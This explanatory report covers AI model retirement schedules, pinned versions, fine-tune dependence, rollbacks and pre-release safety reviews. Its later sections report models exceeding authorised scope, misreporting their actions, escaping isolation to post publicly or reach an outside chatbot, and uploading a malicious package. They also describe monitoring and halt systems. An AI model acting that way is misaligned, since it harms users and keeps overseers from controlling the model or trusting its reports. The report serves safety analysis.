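OpenAI allows itself to give less notice when safety or compliance requires it, which is the nearest thing in these policies to anti-rollback. It has not always given its minimum notice in practice. GPT-5 got exactly six months, but on October 14, 2026, OpenAI gave three months' notice for GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, which it had left available to developers when it removed them from ChatGPT in February. One thread title on the OpenAI community forum calls this a shutdown "without required notice". The complaint looks fair,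 since OpenAI's list gives no safety reason and neither model is obviously a specialised variant.

Anthropic promises less notice, but its *Model deprecations* gives each active model a date before which the company does not expect to retire it, usually a year after release. For Claude Opus 5.5, the date is September 22, 2027. The notice Anthropic gives before a retirement is close to the minimum it promises. It announced the end of Opus 4.5 on November 23, 2026, 60 days before the model's last day.

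Google says that its stable models "usually don't change", but some are available for only about two months. It made Gemini 3.7 Flash generally available on August 13, 2026, and by October 8, eight weeks later, it was sending requests for that model to Gemini 3.8 Flash. Gemini 4 Argon will be available for nine weeks, according to Releasebot's *Gemini API Updates & Release Notes*, which reproduces Google's announcements. By comparison, developers had Claude Sonnet 4.5 for 14 months and will have had GPT-5 for 16.

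A redirected request is harder to notice than a failed one because the product keeps working. A developer who overlooked Google's notice may not realise that a different model is answering. The risk depends on how different the two models are. Yu and colleagues found few regressions from Gemini 3.7 Flash to 3.8 Flash in their search-grading tests. Since December 1, however, Google has also redirected requests for Gemini 2.5 Pro to 3.8 Flash, which belongs to a different product line. Some of those requests may still fail because 3.8 Flash rejects some settings that 2.5 Pro accepted.

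For a casual chat product, a redirect is probably better than an outage. It is worse for a developer like the one who posted *Regarding the deprecation schedule for gemini-3.1-flash-lite-preview on the Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform* on Google's forum, whose system treated the model's output as a strict basis for decisions. Even small changes were a serious risk for that system, and an error message would at least stop it from making decisions with an untested model.

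A developer may be able to keep using a model for longer by switching to another platform that offers it. In mid-November, Google Cloud's *Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform release notes* still listed Gemini 3.5 Flash and 3.7 Flash as supported models for a new service, more than a month after the Gemini API had redirected requests for both. Anthropic lets Amazon set its own retirement dates for Claude on Bedrock, Amazon's platform for AI models.

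### What can change beneath a pinned version

Pinning is meant to keep the weights the same, but the provider can still change the serving system, the safety filters and the rules for requests. In Anthropic's 2025 incident, faults in the serving system made Claude's answers worse while developers kept using the same model names.

The rules for sending requests to a model have their own versions, separate from the model's. Temperature controls how randomly a model chooses each word, and some developers set it to zero to make answers more consistent. Anthropic removed this setting from the version of its programming interface dated October 21, 2026. A developer who adopts that version gets an error for any request that includes temperature, even if the request names an older model that used to accept it.

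This is awkward for organisations that must approve a model before using it. Narayanan and Nagaraj (2026), in *Recursive Governance*, point out that a bank can validate a model one day and be using materially different weights the next, without having changed anything. They propose an automated inventory that regularly checks which version the provider is running and updates the model's approval status if it has changed. This would catch an announced change of version but miss a fault like Anthropic's, where the reported version stayed the same.

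### Why a fine-tune depends on its base

A common way to fine-tune a model is to leave its weights unchanged and train an adapter, a much smaller set of adjustments. If *W* is one of the base model's tables of weights and Δ*W* is the adjustment to it, the fine-tuned model uses *W* + Δ*W*. The adapter stores Δ*W* as two narrow tables whose product is the full adjustment. For a table with 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, which contains about 16.8 million weights, the adapter can store one table of 4,096 by 16 and another of 16 by 4,096. Together they contain 131,072 numbers, less than 1% as many.

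The adjustments make sense only for the weights they were trained with. Suppose one weight in the old base is 2.0 and the customer's task needs 2.5, so the adapter stores +0.5. If the same weight in the new base is 2.4, the old adapter raises it to 2.9, which is too high. In a new generation of models, the weight in that position may do something unrelated. The tables may also have different sizes, in which case the old adapter doesn't fit at all.

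An old adapter is most likely to work on a new base that is only a light retraining of the old one, since most weights will have changed very little. But customers of a closed model usually cannot try this, because the provider holds both the base and the adapter. They can carry over only their training examples, so moving to a new base usually means fine-tuning again and repeating every test. The new fine-tune may differ from the old one even if the examples are identical.

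OpenAI shuts down a fine-tune on the same day as its base model. It is also closing self-serve fine-tuning in stages. In May 2026 it stopped accepting organisations that had never fine-tuned a model, and in July it excluded those that had not used a fine-tune in the previous 60 days. Remaining customers can create new fine-tunes until January 6, 2027.

A company with a fine-tune of GPT-4.1 has until January 6 to train a replacement on the same platform. The base model and the fine-tune both shut down eight days later, on January 14. OpenAI recommends GPT-6 Luna as the successor to GPT-4.1. A company that misses the deadline would have to reproduce its fine-tune's behaviour through instructions alone or train a new one with another provider.

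Google, by contrast, is expanding fine-tuning. It made fine-tuning of several Gemini 3 models generally available on its cloud platform in October 2026 and added Gemini 3.8 Flash in November. These fine-tunes also depend on base models that Google will eventually retire. According to Google Cloud's *model versions*, as of May 2026, the company blocks new access to a model, including for tuning, a month before its retirement date. A developer who finds a fault in an old fine-tune during that month may be unable to train a corrected one.

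### Reverting a model after the rest of the product has changed

Suppose a travel company uses Claude Opus 4.6 to turn customers' emails into refund records. In late October 2026 it switches to Opus 5.5 and makes several other improvements in the same release. Two weeks later, its staff notice that the new model often misses partial refunds. Anthropic still serves Opus 4.6, so the company can go back by changing one name in its code. The rest of the product, however, now suits the newer model:

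| Part | With Opus 4.6 | With Opus 5.5 | After changing only the name back |
|---|---|---|---|
| Request settings | Temperature of zero | No temperature setting | Opus 4.6 runs at its default temperature, so its answers vary more |
| Prompt | Long, with six examples | Short, with none | Opus 4.6 receives instructions nobody has tested on it |
| Output format | One field containing "€120" | Separate fields for amount and currency | Opus 4.6 may fill in the new fields less reliably |
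| Document search | Old embeddings | New embeddings | Search still works |

An embedding is a list of numbers that represents the meaning of a text. The company stores one for each of its refund rules. When an email arrives, a separate embedding model converts it to an embedding too, and the program gives Claude the rules whose embeddings are closest. Search still works after the change of name because the embeddings for the stored rules and the incoming emails both still come from the new embedding model.

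The company might decide it is safer to restore its whole program as it was before the release. That brings back the old prompt, format and settings, but it breaks the search. The old program uses the old embedding model to convert each email into a list of numbers, then compares that list with rules that the new model converted. Lists from the two models are not comparable, so the program will pick more or less random rules. If the lists have the same length, the program may not report an error.

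The company could convert all its rules again with the old embedding model, if that model is still available. Google shut down text-embedding-004 on the Gemini API in January 2026, six weeks after announcing it, although Google Cloud still planned to offer the model until April 2027. Developers can sometimes keep their stored embeddings after a model change. When Google redirected a preview of Gemini Embedding 2 to the finished model in November, it said that both used the same embedding space.

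Another problem is that the old program cannot read the separate amount and currency fields in the refund records from those two weeks. The company could have avoided this by introducing the new format in two steps, as Pokkunuri recommends for ordinary software.

The company's best option is probably to restore Opus 4.6 with the old prompt and the old API version, keep the new embeddings, and add a few lines of code that convert the old output into the new fields. The company has never run this combination, so it needs to test it before customers use it. The rollback is also temporary, since Anthropic may retire Opus 4.6 as early as February 5, 2027.

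Developers make this easier if they keep their prompts and tests themselves. OpenAI used to store both for its customers, but it scheduled its reusable prompts and evaluation tools to shut down on November 30, 2026. It advises developers to move their prompts into their own code.

### Compatibility gates

The travel company could have caught the missed refunds before the switch. Chishti, Oyinloye and Li (2026), in *Test Before You Deploy*, a proposal from April, set out a way for developers to decide whether to accept a new model. It has three parts:

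- A production contract states what the product needs from the model, in terms the developer can measure.
- A set of tests covers each type of risk separately and repeats each test several times.
- A compatibility gate compares the result for each risk with its own threshold, and holds the update for review if any of them falls short.

Their example is an assistant that writes code. The gate might require more than 95% of its database code to pass the tests, all its structured data to follow the required format, and none of its code to violate the security rules. An excellent score for database code cannot make up for a security failure. A phone's health check can be the same for every owner because it tests only whether the system starts, but a gate has to be specific to the product, so the developer must write it.

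Chishti and colleagues tested the idea on seven Claude models with 25 prompts, running each prompt three to five times by hand. Database and login code stayed fairly stable across models, while output for tasks involving structured data varied more. For example, Opus 4.5 wrapped its output in extra information, and Sonnet 4 once wrote JavaScript when the task called for Python. Either could break a program that reads the output, even if a person would consider the answer good.

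The researchers also found that a database function from Sonnet 4 passed every test one day and failed a safety test the next, and suggested that Anthropic might have changed something in its infrastructure. The evidence for this is weak, because if Sonnet 4 had made the mistake on 20% of attempts all along, it would still have had a 41% chance of passing four times in a row (0.8⁴). The researchers used Claude's website, which did not show them exactly which version was running, and they acknowledge that ordinary randomness could explain some differences.

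Chishti and colleagues chose their thresholds by intuition and admit that setting them is an unsolved problem. A strict gate can reject even the model already in use. If that model follows the required format 99.5% of the time, it has about a 63% chance of failing at least once in 200 attempts (1 − 0.995²⁰⁰). Developers could avoid this with a paired test that blocks the update only if the new model is clearly worse than the old one.

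A gate also works only if the developer decides when to switch. With a pinned version, the developer can run the tests first and stay on the old model if the new one fails. If the provider redirects the old name to a new model, that model is already answering customers, and a failed test can only alert the developer. Once the provider has announced a retirement, a developer whose tests fail has until the retirement date to rewrite the prompt or find another model. With Anthropic, that date may be 60 days after the announcement.

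### Models that users can download

Some companies publish their models' weights, as Meta has done with Llama and Alibaba with Qwen. A developer who downloads the weights can keep that version indefinitely, because the publisher cannot retire the copy or replace it with another version. A fine-tune keeps working because its base never changes. The developer can roll back by loading the old weights.

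The developer must then supply the serving system. A model with 8 billion weights takes up about 16 GB at two bytes per weight and fits on a single powerful chip. One with a trillion weights would need about 2,000 GB, spread over many chips. The developer also has to save the serving software, since a different version can change some answers. Many developers pay another company to run the model. If that company stops offering it, they can move the same weights to another provider.

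A developer that publishes a model's weights can no longer withdraw a bad version. OpenAI could move every ChatGPT user off the sycophantic GPT-4o update in about a day because all their conversations ran on its own machines. If it had published those weights, it could have removed the download, released a better model and warned people about the old one, but existing copies would still have worked and OpenAI would not have known who had them. It also could not have enforced a minimum version, because the people running the copies would have controlled the software that loaded them.

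One thread on OpenAI's forum is a request for the company to release the weights of Sora 2, its video generator, before shutting it down. Releasing the weights would be a good solution for developers when a provider retires a model only because it is expensive to run. But nobody could undo the release, so it would be a bad solution for a model that seriously harms some of its users.

### Preserved weights and a model ready to serve

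Anthropic keeps the weights of retired models but doesn't publish them. Its promise to preserve the weights prevents their permanent loss, but it doesn't let developers go back to a retired model. For example, requests to Claude Sonnet 4.5 have failed since November 30, 2026, even though the promise covers its weights.

Anthropic says it retires models to make room for new ones. It acknowledges that this forces users to switch models and takes away models that researchers need for comparisons. It hopes to make past models publicly available again but has not set a date. To do so, it would have to find machines for them, get them running on its current chips and software, connect them to current safety filters, and then test the whole combination, much as the travel company had to test its mixture of old and new parts.

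Some developers may be able to avoid the gap by paying OpenAI for dedicated capacity, which lets them keep using a model after its shutdown date. For a developer who depends on a closed model, this is closer to a working backup than preserved weights are, because the model never stops running. OpenAI does not guarantee this option, and developers have to arrange it through its sales team.

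## GPT-6.1 Astra in 2026: withholding an update, and harm a rollback cannot undo

A company that catches a bad update before release does not need to roll it back. In September 2026, OpenAI decided not to release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to put into ChatGPT and its programming tool Codex the following month. After the sycophantic GPT-4o update, OpenAI had promised to be willing to make this kind of decision. Withholding the update mattered more for this model because people use Astra models as agents that run programs, send messages and change files, and restoring an older model does not reverse those actions.

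### Less lazy and less honest

On September 28, OpenAI confirmed that it was withholding GPT-6.1 Astra, saying that the model "didn't quite meet the bar", according to CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*. Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, explained the decision to The Wall Street Journal. Kanchwala reports in *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'* that the model did worse than its predecessor on two evaluations, one of whether it stayed within the scope the user had authorised and one of whether it correctly reported what it had done.

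Pearl (2026), in *OpenAI Cancels Release of GPT-6.1 Astra Because It ‘Regressed’ on Safety*, quotes the Journal's description of the two faults. The model was not always honest about which actions it had taken. It also pushed ahead with tasks without asking permission, and sometimes used outside tools and services even when this might be unsafe. However, it was less lazy than earlier models. Gangwar (2026), in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra*, says the model should have been a major improvement on GPT-6 Astra, especially at working without human help.

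GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI had released earlier that month, stayed in service, as did the newer GPT-6 Sol and Luna. No user had to change models, and OpenAI had no conversations or memories from a withdrawn version to deal with. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in November, so people who would have received GPT-6.1 in October waited at most two months for the next Astra. The release implies that GPT-6.2 met OpenAI's standards, but it may not have matched GPT-6 on both of the evaluations GPT-6.1 had failed.

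### Why a mixed result is hard to judge

Unlike a phone that fails to start, GPT-6.1 Astra had improvements to weigh against its failures, and both may have had the same source. A model that always looks for a way around obstacles avoids the laziness of stopping at the first one, but it may do something the user never agreed to. Jain told the Journal that "for anything regarding safety and alignment, there's a trade off", and that OpenAI had to find the right line between staying within scope and avoiding laziness.

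As an invented example, suppose the old model gives up on 10 tasks in every 100 and oversteps its authority in one, while the new model gives up on four and oversteps in three. The new model has fewer bad outcomes, seven instead of 11, but the old model is better if overstepping does more than three times as much damage as giving up. It probably does less damage than that for someone drafting an essay, but for a company that lets the model manage its servers, one unauthorised deletion could easily do more damage than a hundred abandoned tasks.

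The decline in honesty was arguably the more serious of the two because it also makes other faults harder to detect. A person who gives an agent an hour's work often relies on the agent's account of what it did. If the agent wrongly reports that it tested a program, the user may not find out until the program fails. Users would then report fewer faults than the new version produces, so a company that planned to release the model and revert it if users objected might take a long time to revert it.

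### Actions that outlast the model

A rollback changes which model handles the next request, but it doesn't undo what the withdrawn model already did. If that model emailed a confidential document to the wrong person, that person still has it. If it deleted a file, the user can restore the file only if a copy exists elsewhere. If it published code, anyone may have copied the code before its owner removed it.

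OpenAI had a mild case of this with an internal model designed to work alone for long periods. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes the model working on a public contest to train a small language model in as few steps as possible. Its instructions were to post its results only to the company's internal Slack. The contest's rules asked for entries on GitHub, a public site for sharing code, so the model got around restrictions meant to block outside access and posted there. OpenAI quickly closed the entry, but other participants had already seen it. Six later record-setting entries cite it, including one by Anthropic's Opus 4.7, which another company was testing on the contest. The leak helped other researchers, but OpenAI could not have taken the idea back if it had been a trade secret.

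*An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, which Anthropic published in September 2026, describes a more harmful case. Claude Mythos 5 was taking a hacking test and had been told it had no internet access, but a configuration error had left the connection open. The model uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository, and 15 systems installed it. Anthropic could stop using the model at once, but this would not remove the package from those systems or undo anything the model had done through them. The systems' owners had to be told, and any repair was up to them.

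Anthropic had seen no sign of behaviour this serious in its checks before release. The test ran without the safeguards used on released models, and Anthropic considers such behaviour unlikely in ordinary use. The case is therefore better evidence of how far the damage can spread than of how often customers would encounter it.

An earlier model might not have been safer either. Anthropic's assessment covers four incidents involving four models, including an early version of the older Opus 4.6. In a later recreation of the Mythos 5 test, that model took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for the newer Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1. A rate of 30% is still worrying, but for this fault Anthropic would have done better to update than to roll back. Detection was also slow, as Anthropic did not find the January 2026 incident with Opus 4.6 until August.

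### Reviews at three stages

Since a rollback cannot repair this kind of harm, a company has to limit what a model can do until it has evidence that the model is safe. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on November 18, 2026, sets out three stages for this. A model and its safeguards must pass a safety review before the model moves to the next stage, according to a summary in 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026).

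| Stage | How people use the model | Main protections |
|---|---|---|
| Research | Researchers train and test it in isolation | Isolation and monitoring |
| Internal deployment | Employees use it for real work | The model's own training, safety filters and monitoring |
| External deployment | The public and other organisations use it | The model's own training, safety filters and later investigation |

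The second stage is a large step because the model leaves isolation and can reach the internet and OpenAI's Slack messages, source code and internal systems. Before allowing this, OpenAI tests whether the model tries to get around security limits. It also replays records of past work in Codex to see how the model behaves. During this stage, OpenAI monitors all use of its most advanced models. Employees who use Codex must normally turn on Auto-Review, a feature that identifies potentially dangerous actions and sends them back to the user.

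Like Android's trial of a new system, the internal stage lets a new version fail while the damage is still limited. Unlike Android's trial, it also gives employees time to notice when a model runs normally but behaves badly.

OpenAI also believes that structured safety documents should be required before any further reinforcement learning on its most advanced models. *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, which OpenAI published on the day it confirmed the GPT-6.1 decision, borrows the safety case from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system's risks are acceptable. OpenAI calls full safety cases an aspiration and admits that they are hard to make as rigorous for AI as for aircraft, because each new level of capability can bring unexpected behaviour.

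### Halting a job and restoring a model

OpenAI's *Control Room* describes a central system that OpenAI can use when monitoring finds a problem during research. The system stops a model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene. 凤凰网's *OpenAI部署“Control Room”控制系统* (2026) explains the steps. The monitoring system sends Control Room the ID of the job to be stopped. The next time that job asks the model for output, the serving software checks whether the job still has permission and refuses the request. This can take up to 35 seconds because the software temporarily stores earlier permissions. If Control Room fails, the software refuses all requests that depend on it.

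Halting a job is much simpler than reverting to an earlier model, because nothing has to take the job's place. A research team can wait a few days for an experiment to resume, but if OpenAI halted ChatGPT's main model without a replacement, its users would lose service. For this reason, Android falls back to the old system when a new one fails, whereas Control Room falls back to no output. Control Room covers only research jobs, and OpenAI says that its public service has separate means of taking a model offline.

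The 35 seconds begin only once a person decides to stop the job or a monitor triggers the stop automatically. On September 20, an agent in training found a gap in its isolation and sent questions to an outside chatbot. Monitoring detected this within 15 minutes and a person began to investigate three minutes later, but OpenAI took about another two and a half hours to stop the job. A faster switch would have shortened only the part of that delay after the decision to stop. OpenAI now stops such jobs automatically when monitoring detects that a model has reached the internet.

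### Whether companies must keep an earlier model ready

The measures that 日本時事新聞 describes cover isolation, testing, monitoring, halting and incident disclosure, but not a duty to keep a tested earlier model ready to take over. OpenAI comes closer in its July account of its long-running model, writing that testing before release must go together with "the ability to pause or roll back when needed". The principle is sensible but leaves open which version the company should keep, how quickly that version must be able to take over, and whether anyone has to practise the switch.

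OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, from May 2026, has more legal weight. It explains how the company meets a Californian law on advanced AI and serves as the public summary of its safety framework under the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI. OpenAI commits not to deploy a model whose remaining risk is unacceptable unless further measures reduce that risk. After an incident, its teams must contain the harm, investigate the cause and work on a lasting solution. Neither the passage on safety measures nor the one on incidents requires OpenAI to have an earlier model ready. The EU code itself may still require this, since the framework is only OpenAI's summary of its own compliance.

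The framework also addresses much larger harms than most regressions cause. Its examples of severe harm include a single incident that contributes to more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. An updated model that flatters people, or tells a programmer it ran a test when it didn't, would rarely cause that much harm.

Other companies' frameworks have a similar focus. *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) assesses 12 of them, all concerned with catastrophic risks, against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, compares companies' policies in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*. The elements they share include conditions for halting development, schedules for testing and rules for oversight. A commitment to halt development covers when a company should stop work on a new model,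 but not what its customers should use if a released one fails. METR adds that each policy is different, so an individual company may have promised more.

UN Regulation 156 at least requires cars to have a way to recover from a failed update, while AI companies have so far largely decided for themselves whether to release one of their model updates. Jackson (2026), in *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*, gives OpenAI credit for withholding the model but argues that a private company should not decide whether a potentially dangerous product reaches the public.

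### The case against strict gates

Strict reviews have drawbacks. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* predicts that customers will wait longer for new agents and says safety monitoring during development needs 20% more computing. While they wait, users are left with the old model's faults. If Anthropic had refused to release any model that took harmful actions in 30% of its recreated tests, people might have kept using one that took them in 80%. A review should therefore compare a new model with the one already in service as well as with a fixed standard.

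Critics of strict gates can also point out that no set of tests will catch everything. OpenAI's long-running model passed the company's existing evaluations, and its faults appeared only when employees used it. OpenAI paused access, turned the failures into new tests, and improved the model and its monitoring before restoring it. When it replayed a small set of the earlier situations, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions, and those they missed were minor. OpenAI could not have built these tests as easily without first seeing the failures.

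Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes the newsletter thezvi, praised the pause, but the failures did not surprise him. If he is right, OpenAI could have tested for at least some of them in advance. The episode also supports a small, closely watched trial over a quick public release, because OpenAI found the faults while only its own employees had access.

A small trial will still miss rare faults. If a model does something harmful in one job out of 10,000, a company would need to watch about 30,000 jobs to have a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. Among a million jobs from the public, the same fault would occur about 100 times. Some faults will inevitably reach the public, so it helps to make the model's actions easier to reverse. An agent can copy a file before changing it, much as Android saves the owner's data before trying a new system. It can also hold an email for a few minutes before sending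 it, or ask the user to approve anything it is about to publish. Once an email has been sent or code is public, the company can only warn the people affected.
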